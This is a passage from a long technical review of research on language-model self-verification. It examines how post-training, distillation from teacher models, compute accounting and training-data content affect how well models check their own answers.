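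Among the post-trained models, gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, somewhat larger when it verified those of other models in its family, and potentially largest when it verified those of models from other families. More accurate solvers didn't gain more from self-verification. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

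Differences in solver strength probably explain part of this pattern. When a strong model verifies other families' work, many of the solvers are weaker than it is. They leave more errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker solvers' errors are easier to catch. A larger gain across families therefore doesn't by itself establish that a model is biased towards its own answers.

### What changed after post-training

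To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared 12 post-trained Qwen models with their base versions. Solver accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When checking their own answers, the post-trained models in both families rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and they gained less from filtering. Both families got better at checking answers from other model families, especially Qwen3.

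The base and post-trained models in each pair share the same pretraining, and they judged nearly the same pool of answers when verifying other families' work. The improvement there suggests that post-training made the models better judges without any additional pretraining compute. A general increase in confidence after post-training, described in the previous section, can't fully explain the extra false positives in self-verification, because it should also have hurt verification across families, which instead improved.

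The fall in self-verification gain is harder to interpret because the solvers improved at the same time. A more accurate solver makes fewer errors for a verifier to catch, and those errors are probably subtler. The study also capped each output at 8,192 tokens and discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. Long-reasoning models probably reached that limit most often on hard problems, so their scores may omit some failures that a verifier could have caught.

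*When Does Verification Pay Off?* attributes the changes mainly to GRPO, but Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had very different post-training. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba first tuned Qwen2.5 on more than a million example responses, then trained it on about 150,000 pairs of better and worse responses. After that, it applied GRPO with a reward model that also scored qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, but only for the flagship models. The five Qwen3 models in the before-and-after comparison have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained those to imitate larger Qwen3 models instead. The comparison therefore measures the overall effect of each family's post-training, and doesn't show how much of that effect comes from reinforcement learning.

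### Have reasoning models already done the checking?

Song and colleagues found that gains from self-verification rise with pretraining compute, which seems to contradict the small gains in strong models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* points out that Song and colleagues studied older models, and that the older families it tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, also gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. It suggests that the newer models check themselves unprompted while solving. A search for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong" found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

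The two studies contradict each other less when compared on the same measure. *Mind the Gap* found that the relative gap rises with compute, but verifier gain corresponds to the absolute gap, which showed no trend with compute in that paper either. Both studies could be right even if no model ever checked itself unprompted.

The keyword count is also weak evidence for the explanation. It compares two model families that use these phrases with two that rarely do, and the families also differ in training data, age, post-training and accuracy. A solution counts if it contains even one listed phrase, and the list includes "mistake" and "I made", which can appear in an ordinary answer. The count also doesn't measure whether a check changed anything.

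In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and one of the small DeepSeek-R1 models. Another model marked every place where a solution reached a candidate answer, so that the researchers could compare the first candidate with later ones. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

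More than 90% of the reasoning between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of a model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reconsidered their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where reconsidering would presumably have been more useful.

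This weakens the idea that reasoning models gain little from verification because they have already corrected most of their errors. A simpler explanation is that a model that misses an error while solving a problem often misses it afterwards too. Still, 1.4 to 3.5 points is about as much as filtering added for the Qwen-1.5 4B and 72B models in *Mind the Gap*, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ. Unprompted checking during the solution could therefore have reduced the gain from later verification by roughly that amount.

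Kang and colleagues' figures also leave out checks a model makes before it reaches any answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that reasoning models frequently recheck intermediate results, for example by redoing a sum. Such checks could prevent a wrong first answer, and their effect would then appear in these figures as better solving.

Kang and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Training on text full of checking evidently improved the models' ability to solve problems much more than their ability to correct themselves.

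### Similar models may share blind spots

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* offers a second explanation, that verifiers are too willing to accept solutions that resemble their own. The researchers represented the content of solutions from 12 post-trained models as numerical vectors and measured how similar each solver's vectors were to each verifier's. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. Greater similarity also went with a smaller gain across families, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear relationship.

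They repeated the analysis with a different measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text. False positives again rose with similarity. The gain again fell with similarity when the two models came from different families, but it rose very slightly when they came from the same family. The evidence that similarity reduces the gain therefore comes mainly from pairs of models in different families.

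Two models that make the same mistake will approve each other's wrong answers even without a preference for familiar writing. The models in a similar pair may also both be strong, which would make the solver's errors hard for any verifier to catch. The study excluded self-verification from this analysis because each model provides only one data point.

Unprompted checking and similarity can both make a second check less useful. When the model in the earlier example repeated its own check, the second pass failed because the model had already checked the answers and because it made the same mistakes again. But the two explanations predict different results for an outside verifier. If the solver has already removed the errors that are easy to catch, every verifier should gain less from its answers, whereas a dissimilar verifier should still do well if the problem is that similar models miss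 the same errors. Testing this requires comparing verifiers on the same solver's answers, but the study's main results average over solvers.

Qwen3 also allows a more direct test because users can switch off its long reasoning. Researchers could have the same model solve problems with and without reasoning, then verify both sets of answers in the same way. If unprompted checking explains the small gains, they should be larger for answers produced without reasoning. The comparison would have to match the questions and allow for the difference in solver accuracy, but it would hold the model's training constant.

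### Training a model to judge instead of to solve

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, targeted judging skill directly. They trained two separate versions of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, using 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. One version earned rewards for solving the problems, and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. Each batch for the second version had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting all of them would have been correct only half the time.

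Training the smallest model to solve problems made it more accurate at solving them but no better at judging its own solutions. To see whether this held more generally, the researchers had all the models judge solutions written by a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows the results and the average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge | Solving accuracy after training to solve | After training to judge |
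|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to judge solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did, and their solutions were shorter. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens after training to judge and 4,458 after training to solve, with nearly the same accuracy. When the researchers gave 7B models partial solutions containing deliberate errors, the one trained to judge recovered far more often than the others.

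The claim that learning to solve doesn't improve judging holds for the two smaller models but looks doubtful for the largest, at 7B, where training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training to judge did. Plain accuracy also depends on the share of right answers in the test, so some of these changes could come from the models accepting more or fewer answers overall. A test on the 1.5B model's own answers gives the claim stronger support. After training to judge, adding the model's verdicts to a majority vote over 32 attempts improved results on three of four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. After training to solve, adding them improved results on one benchmark by 0.2 points and worsened them on two.

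Comparing model sizes is the most useful way to assess the claim about compute. Before the extra training, the 7B model judged 18.9 points more accurately than the 1.5B model. The difference was 22.9 points after training to solve, but only 7.2 after training to judge. Each model's pretraining was the same in all three cases, so the apparent benefit of size depended heavily on the later training. With extra training, the 1.5B model judged more accurately than the 3B model without it. But the larger models were better judges in all three cases, which is consistent with pretraining improving judgment. Chen and colleagues didn't test models above 7B, so the difference might shrink or grow at larger sizes.

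Some developers now use this kind of training. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models jointly to solve problems and verify their own solutions, because models tend to judge their own wrong solutions correct. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes switching to a self-verification phase whenever progress in solving stalls. Anyone who compares released models without accounting for such differences could easily mistake their effects for an effect of scale.

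### Does post-training create the ability or amplify it?

Pretraining compute may have little to do with how well reasoning models check their answers if post-training creates that ability. But compute could still matter a good deal if post-training only strengthens an ability that pretraining supplied, even when the ability becomes visible only after post-training.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for the mechanism it uses to check its answers. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, the model tries several combinations, labels each failure as "not 28", and then writes that 40 × 14 / 20 works.

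The researchers suspected that the model verified an attempt by looking back at the target in the prompt. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target. Switching off those 33 heads almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, and it went on trying combinations. Switching off three of them had nearly the same effect.

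Lee and colleagues then gave the original base model five worked examples of the puzzle. With these examples, the model could solve the puzzle and label attempts in the same format, and switching off the 33 heads disrupted its verification too. The three heads mattered less than they did after reinforcement learning. They therefore suggest that the training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer places. In a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, switching off the corresponding heads often made the model reject a correct solution at first, then write "wait" and accept it. This suggests that the larger model has a more extensive mechanism.

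This is good evidence that pretraining supplied part of the mechanism for one very simple kind of check. CountDown gives the target in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers. The milk problem doesn't come with $616 in the prompt, so checking that answer requires redoing the reasoning.

Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it didn't write "wait" or "recheck" noticeably more often, and it was already writing "recheck" before the training. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills from pretraining. But they also suggest that this model may have been too small to develop new forms of checking quickly, or may have seen too many short MATH-like examples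 during pretraining.

If pretraining gives models the ability to check their answers, we might expect larger models with similar post-training to check more reliably. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) predicted this before testing models from 0.5B to 32B. Three of the six tasks presented a flawed report, such as one that studied only successful startups to find out what makes startups succeed. The other three asked for a diagnosis without the evidence needed to make one, as in "My model performs poorly. How do you think I should improve it?"

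When instructed to withhold judgment until the evidence arrived, the 7B model kept requesting the evidence in 11 of 15 cases, the 14B model in none, and the 32B model in five. With a seven-step verification protocol, the models from 3B upwards produced the expected headings in all 60 responses to the flawed reports. Only one of those responses contained a check that met the study's criteria, the same number as without the protocol.

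Yin's study doesn't measure how well models judge their own answers. It has only six tasks, relies on two AI raters, and uses a compressed version of the 32B model, so the dip at 14B may not extend to other tasks. The contrast between headings and actual checks is much starker than that dip, which is another reason not to treat words like "wait" and "let me check" as a measure of verification.

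## Distillation from larger teachers

Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model. Part of what the small models can do therefore comes from compute that Alibaba used to train the larger ones. A distilled 3B model may check its answers better than a 3B model could have learned to do without a teacher, but its own pretraining compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

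### What a student can learn from its teacher

NVIDIA distinguishes two main styles of distillation on its developer site. In the classical one, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for this. At its simplest setting, with a temperature of 1, the loss at each position in the text is:

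loss = − Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, where P_T(x) is the teacher's probability for that token and P_S(x) is the student's. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula but replaces the teacher's probabilities with 100% on the token that came next in the text. In the other style of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text.

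Suppose a teacher reads a worked solution and assigns 70% probability to the verdict "correct" and 30% to "incorrect". The student minimizes the loss above by assigning the same probabilities, so it learns the teacher's confidence as well as its opinion. If the teacher is overconfident, the student will tend to become overconfident too. Written verdicts can pass on the same confidence if the developer samples them at random, because about 70% of them will be "correct". But if the developer always takes the teacher's most likely verdict, every copy will be "correct" and the student will learn to be certain.

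Training a student to match only some of the teacher's probabilities can cause a similar distortion. Storing a probability for every token takes a lot of space, so some developers keep only the largest few. If a teacher gives 60% to one token, 20% to another and spreads the rest thinly, keeping the top two and rescaling them gives 75% and 25%. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which students trained on the teacher's top five probabilities became overconfident, which the researchers corrected by adjusting the temperature.

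A student model probably picks up checking habits more easily from a teacher's written answers than from matching its probabilities on ordinary web text. A written solution may include a recheck of the 24 unsold gallons in the milk problem, and the student learns to write similar rechecks. Matching probabilities trains the student to predict the same next words as the teacher, but web text seldom shows anyone checking a sum. Both methods can improve problem solving, and both can pass on mistakes. If the teacher tends to leave out the unsold gallons, the student may learn both to answer $700 and to accept $700 when it checks.

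Some developers combine the two styles in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher corrects the student's probabilities at each token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that this method can worsen overconfidence while it improves capability, but *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's corrections can also reduce overconfidence.

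A teacher's size is a poor predictor of what its student will learn. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained the same student model, which has under a billion parameters, on summaries of about 400 articles. The summaries came from one of two 8B teachers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama. The DeepSeek model's student scored 75.1 for summary quality, while the Llama model's student scored 56.9, no better than a student with no teacher. Summarizing isn't verification, but an 18-point difference between students of same-sized teachers suggests that "distilled" shouldn't be treated as a single yes-or-no property.

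### Counting the teacher's compute

Busbridge and colleagues split the cost of distillation into the student's training, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's own training. With the usual approximation of 2N operations for one prediction, their formula becomes:

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + s × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D_S and D_T are their training tokens, and s is the share of the teacher's training compute that we count toward this student's compute. The middle term has a 2 instead of a 6 because the teacher makes predictions without being updated.

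The table uses Llama 3.2 3B as a realistic example. Meta trained it partly to match the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B, using up to 9 trillion training tokens according to NVIDIA's published model information. The table assumes that the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens and made a prediction for every token the student trained on. The last column applies the slope from the earlier fit to 16 base models, which was 6.0 points of relative gap per tenfold increase in compute.

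| What we count | Total FLOPs | Multiple of the student's own compute | Shift along the log₁₀ axis | Predicted rise in relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 | 0.94 | 5.7 points |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 12.7 | 1.10 | 6.6 points |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 47.7 | 1.68 | 10.1 points |

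So the compute figure for the same model can vary by a factor of more than 30, depending on what it includes. Even the smallest addition, the compute used for the teacher's predictions, would have been enough for ordinary training of the student on another 70 trillion tokens.

The teacher adds much less compute if it writes answers instead. Writing a million solutions of 4,000 tokens each would take the 70B teacher about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.3% of the student's own pretraining compute. The second row of the table would then barely differ from the first, and nearly all the uncertainty would come from how much of the teacher's training compute to include.

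There is no natural value for that share. Meta would presumably have trained the 70B model anyway, which is a reason to count none of its training compute toward the student. But the student couldn't have had this teacher without that training, which is a reason to count some of it. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students would change each student's total whenever Meta trained another one.

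Adding the teacher's compute is also a poor measure of how much the teacher helped. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and found that the teacher's own loss was the only thing about the teacher that affected the student's loss, however the developer had reached it. Past a certain point, better teachers produced worse students. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found a similar reversal when they gave the same 1.7B student 24 different teachers. A 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%. An 8B teacher trained on the same number of tokens, with almost five times the compute, improved it by only 2.8%.

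For the causal question, it therefore seems best to count only the student's own compute and treat the teacher as part of the training recipe. The treatment is then well defined (ten times the compute, same teacher), and an analyst can record distillation as a separate variable. Total compute, including the teacher's, is more relevant to anyone asking how much compute it takes to produce a small model that checks its answers well. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute budget has to cover training the teacher too, ordinary pretraining always reaches a lower loss than distillation. A distilled model can look efficient mainly because someone else supplied the compute to train its teacher.

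### Which small models had teachers

Developers' reports describe distillation at different stages:

| Student models | Stage | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Pretraining | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Smaller Gemma 2 models | Pretraining | A larger model |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Pretraining and post-training | An undisclosed larger model |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Post-training | Larger Qwen3 models |
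| Smaller DeepSeek-R1 models | Post-training | The full-size DeepSeek-R1 |

The Llama 3.2 entry comes from Meta's announcement *Llama 3.2* (2024), which also describes a second way for a small model to benefit from a larger one's training. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or cutting parts out of it, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. Training the 8B model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than four times as many as training the 3B model itself, and no row in the accounting table includes this compute.

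Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) gives the same probability-matching loss as above and mentions that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. The Gemma 3 entry relies on a summary of developers' reports by Davidson and colleagues, who found no mention of distillation in Qwen3's pretraining.

The stage at which distillation happens matters for studies that, like *Mind the Gap*, compare only base models. Using only base models would still avoid the distillation listed here for Qwen3, but not for Llama 3.2 or Gemma 3, whose base models were themselves trained with teachers. The four families in the 16-model fit came out before these three, so this is mostly a problem for anyone repeating the study with newer models.

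What counts as distillation is also unclear. Davidson and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4 models as undistilled, but Phi-4-mini was pretrained mostly on synthetic data, which may amount to training on a teacher's written answers.

### How distillation biases the trend

Suppose three models in a family are trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, and without teachers their relative gaps would be 2%, 8% and 14%. The true slope is then 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer distils only the smallest model, and this adds 4 points to its gap, the gaps become 6%, 8% and 14%. The fitted slope falls from 6 to 4, although the effect of compute hasn't changed.

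In general, if distillation adds δ points to some of the models:

fitted slope = true slope + δ × Cov(d, log₁₀ C) / Var(log₁₀ C)

Here d is 1 for a distilled model and 0 for the rest. Developers mostly distil their smaller models, so the covariance is negative, and the help those models get from distillation flattens the line. Treating Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as one family would produce this pattern, because only the 1B and 3B models had teachers. If every model in a family is distilled and benefits equally, d doesn't vary within the family and the family's intercept absorbs the effect.

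Adding the teacher's compute wouldn't correct the slope. If the compute for the 70B teacher's predictions were included, Llama 3.2 3B would have about twice the compute of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta pruned it from. The smaller model would then be to the right of the larger one, and the line between them would probably slope downwards.

When model families are pooled, distillation can make compute look less important if the newer, smaller models have teachers and the older, larger ones don't. For example, suppose an older family has gaps of 4% at 10²³ FLOPs and 10% at 10²⁴. A newer family would have had gaps of −2% at 10²² and 4% at 10²³, but distillation adds 6 points to both, making them 4% and 10%. Within each family, the gap grows by 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, but a single line fitted to all four models rises by only 3. If the distilled family had more compute than the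 older one, the line would be too steep instead.

All of this assumes that a teacher improves the student's score. That seems likely for the relative gap, which rises with solver accuracy even when judgment stays the same. But if the student is overconfident, more of its wrong answers may pass a fixed cutoff, which would make δ negative and the slope within a family too steep.

### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 at three sizes

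Davidson and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of verification across current commercial models trained with teachers. They asked three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three of Gemini 3 about facts from 2002 to 2024: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Each model had to produce the fact and, separately, judge a correct statement and a corrupted one. The table gives averages over the three subjects at low reasoning effort. Verification accuracy is the average of the last two columns.

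| Model | Produces the right fact | Verification accuracy | Gap | Accepts correct statements | Rejects incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 points | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 points | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 points | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 89% | 75% |
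| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 points | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap between verifying and generating. In both families, the smaller models are worse at verifying and at generating, and the gap widens only because generation falls faster than verification.

This gap also differs from the one in *Mind the Gap* in that it is simply verification accuracy minus generation accuracy. A model that knew nothing would have a gap of about 50 points, because it would judge half the statements correctly by guessing but would almost never guess a closing price. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, although its verdicts are worse than chance. It accepts 71% of incorrect statements and only 49% of correct ones. Its generation score of zero partly reflects refusals, since it often declined to name a lottery result but never declined to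 judge one.

In the GPT family, verification scores fall from 23 points above the 50% expected from guessing to 13 points above, and then to 11 points below, as the models get smaller. In the Gemini family, they fall from 33 points above to 32 and then to 17. On this measure, the larger models are clearly better verifiers.

In the last two columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts correct statements about as often as it rejects incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Flash leans towards acceptance, with a gap of 14 points between the two rates, and Flash Lite has a gap of 22. All three GPT models lean the same way by 18 to 20 points, so their bias doesn't depend much on size. A model with this bias would be poor at filtering its own answers. The bias probably isn't a fixed result of distillation, because it changes so much with reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to medium removed Flash Lite's bias but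 increased GPT-5.4 mini's from 18 to 49 points.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation in any case, because distillation changes together with model size. Davidson and colleagues list the small and medium models in both families as distilled, without citing a source for this, and the large ones as undistilled. Flash Lite also differs in quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. The researchers say it uses 4 bits per parameter, and this alone could affect its verdicts. The companies also don't publish the models' pretraining compute.

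The smaller models had also rarely learned a fact that the largest model in their family hadn't. Distillation could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that small models mainly learn the facts that appear most often in their training text, so those trained without a teacher would probably show much the same pattern.

### A distilled model that departs from the trend

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested five open models by having them answer multiple-choice questions, then measuring how much probability each gave to "True" when asked whether its choice was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, AUROC rose from 0.77 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was distilled from the full-size R1 and has slightly more parameters than Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.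 On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scored 0.49 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.67.

The result is only weak evidence about distillation, because the DeepSeek model failed at answering the questions as well as at checking its answers. It got 28% of the science questions right, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. TinyLlama, a 1.1B chat model, was right equally often and had an AUROC of 0.53.

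The test format may explain this. The model had learned from its teacher to reason at length before answering, but the test scored each option directly and then read off the probability of a one-word verdict, without letting the model reason first. The study also loaded its larger models in 4-bit form. Its author does not claim that distillation caused the difference, and notes that instruction tuning or pretraining data could explain it instead.

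A more informative comparison would add Llama-3.1-8B, the model DeepSeek started from, and let both models reason first. DeepSeek's students did reason in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, but their gains were small, which could simply be because they were better at solving the problems.

### Training on one's own answers

"Distillation" can also refer to training without a larger teacher. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters answer questions in mathematics, science and programming, eight times each. The same model then checked every answer in three ways:

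- It worked out what question the answer seemed to address and compared that with the real one.
- It looked for errors of fact and logic.
- It judged whether the answer was correct.

The model ran each check five times, and an answer entered the training set only if it passed every time. The model then trained on those answers, without access to known solutions.

Average accuracy on two new mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for the smallest model, 8.4 for the 4B model and 4.6 for the 8B model. Checking mattered for the 4B model, which got worse at programming when trained on unfiltered answers and better when trained on filtered ones. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with a single question about correctness, the model's gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

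Because the student is its own teacher here, the 6ND estimate doesn't miss any pretraining compute from a larger model. It still omits the compute for generating and checking the answers, which can be considerable, since the same procedure can take up to 168 model calls for one question.

These results show that self-verification was good enough to produce useful training data at all three sizes. Lee and Liang measured only how well the models solved problems, so it's unclear whether they became better verifiers. The gains don't rise steadily with size, perhaps because the 8B model could already solve many of the training questions. "No external teacher" applies only to this stage of training. Alibaba had already trained all three models to imitate larger Qwen3 models, so their ability to check answers may have come partly from those larger models.

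### Isolating the teacher's contribution

A clean experiment would pretrain models of several sizes twice, once with a teacher and once without, and keep everything else the same. Each model would then judge both a shared set of answers and its own. The difference between the two versions at each size would be the teacher's effect on self-verification, and the change in that difference across sizes would show how much distillation flattens or steepens the trend. A third version could use the teacher's share of the compute to train on more tokens, to test whether the teacher adds anything that extra training wouldn't.

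Lu and Liu have already run the basic comparison, training students with and without a teacher while keeping model size, training text, data order and random seed the same, so the teacher's signal was the only planned difference. Even a teacher trained with a quarter of the student's compute improved average benchmark accuracy by 1.3%. (They report the best of six weightings of the two losses for each teacher, so part of this small gain could come from that selection.) They measured how well the students predicted text and answered benchmark questions, but not how well they judged answers. Testing verification in models like these would take little compute compared with training them, though 1.7B-parameter students trained on 50 billion tokens may be too weak to verify much.

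Post-training experiments come closer to measuring the right outcome. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tries to improve self-verification in three Qwen3.5 models that carry out command-line tasks. Each model, as the student, begins a task, and a stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, takes over and finishes it. The student then trains only on the teacher's part of the successful attempts. Comparing each student before and after this training holds its pretraining fixed. But practice on the tasks might help regardless of which model wrote the examples, so attributing any improvement to the teacher would also require a comparison with a student trained on its own successful endings.

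Studies also have to measure whether the student's judgments are correct. *Mid-Harness* (2026) trained a small verifier on the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that, when choosing among possible next actions, it agreed with its teacher more often than before. That alone doesn't show that the verifier became more accurate, because copying its teacher's mistakes would also increase agreement.

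## Training data and benchmark contamination

The estimate C ≈ 6ND counts the tokens a model trains on, whatever they contain. A trillion tokens of shopping pages add as much compute as a trillion tokens of worked mathematics, but they won't do as much for a model that has to decide whether Mrs. Lim made $616 or $700. People often run together three kinds of text that could help it:

- Relevant data teaches something useful in general. In a forum post, for example, a dairy farmer adds up her week's sales, notices that she has counted milk she never sold, and corrects the total.
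- Training on the test task uses material that resembles the benchmark's task without containing its questions. A developer might generate thousands of problems like "A baker makes 120 rolls, keeps 15 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does he earn?", each with a short worked solution that ends in the answer, $210.
- Contamination is the presence of the benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. Here the model has read the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, along with the answer $616.

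The farmer's post might make a model better at checking sums of any kind. The baker problem might too, but it also teaches the layout of GSM8K problems, so it probably helps more on that benchmark than elsewhere. Training on "$616" may help with only one question. All three can raise a self-verification score without a larger training run. They distort the measured effect of compute only if larger models are trained on more or less of such text than smaller ones, or if the same text affects large and small models differently.

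### Text that shows checking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown, the number puzzle in which Lee and colleagues looked for a verification mechanism. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

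The researchers had GPT-4o-mini search the models' written solutions for four habits: verifying results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, the 3B Qwen showed all four much more often than the 3B Llama did. Llama-3.1-70B generally showed them more often than the 3B Llama, but it still rarely backtracked, and it trailed the 3B Qwen on all four. By the 6ND estimate, which excludes compute used by teacher models, the 70B model took about 40 times as much compute to train as the 3B Llama. Scale seems to have helped, but less than whatever was different about Qwen's training recipe.

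Comparing two models from different developers can't show what caused the difference between them, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's training. They first fine-tuned it briefly on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display reasoning habits such as backtracking. When the solutions included backtracking, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as long as they showed the habits. Filler text of the same length didn't help, and Llama's accuracy stayed at 30 to 35%.

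Their other experiment comes closer to pretraining. They picked two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, one that showed the habits and one that hardly did. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved little. Because the same model rewrote both sets, the rewriting alone can't explain the difference.

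Those 8.3 million tokens took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly a millionth of Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining compute, so the two versions would be indistinguishable by compute on a chart of scores against compute. The content of the training text can therefore change how much a model checks its work, and what it gains from further training, with almost no change in compute. The study counted written checks and measured puzzle solving, but it didn't measure whether the checks were any good. Kang and colleagues found that most reconsideration in reasoning models changes nothing.

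Mistakes in the training text could also matter. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with an error. He measured how much probability a model gave the correct version compared with every error his generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

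When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, chose the correct version 59% of the time. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size chose the correct version between 44% and 49% of the time, or close to 50% once Krestnikov compared only completions of equal length. These models are tiny, and they were choosing between derivations rather than judging whether an answer was correct. But if many people on the web make the same mistake, such as counting unsold milk as sold, a larger model may not learn to reject it just by training on more of the same text.

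A broader study, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that data is the main difference between recipes. It used more than 6,000 versions of models saved at various points in training to relate loss on general text to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size and even when their architectures were very different. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially.

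That is reassuring for comparisons within a family whose models share their training data, but less so for Qwen-2, whose 0.5B model was trained on a different mix from the others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested ordinary benchmark questions, not verification, which could depend on data in other ways.

### Worked solutions inside pretraining

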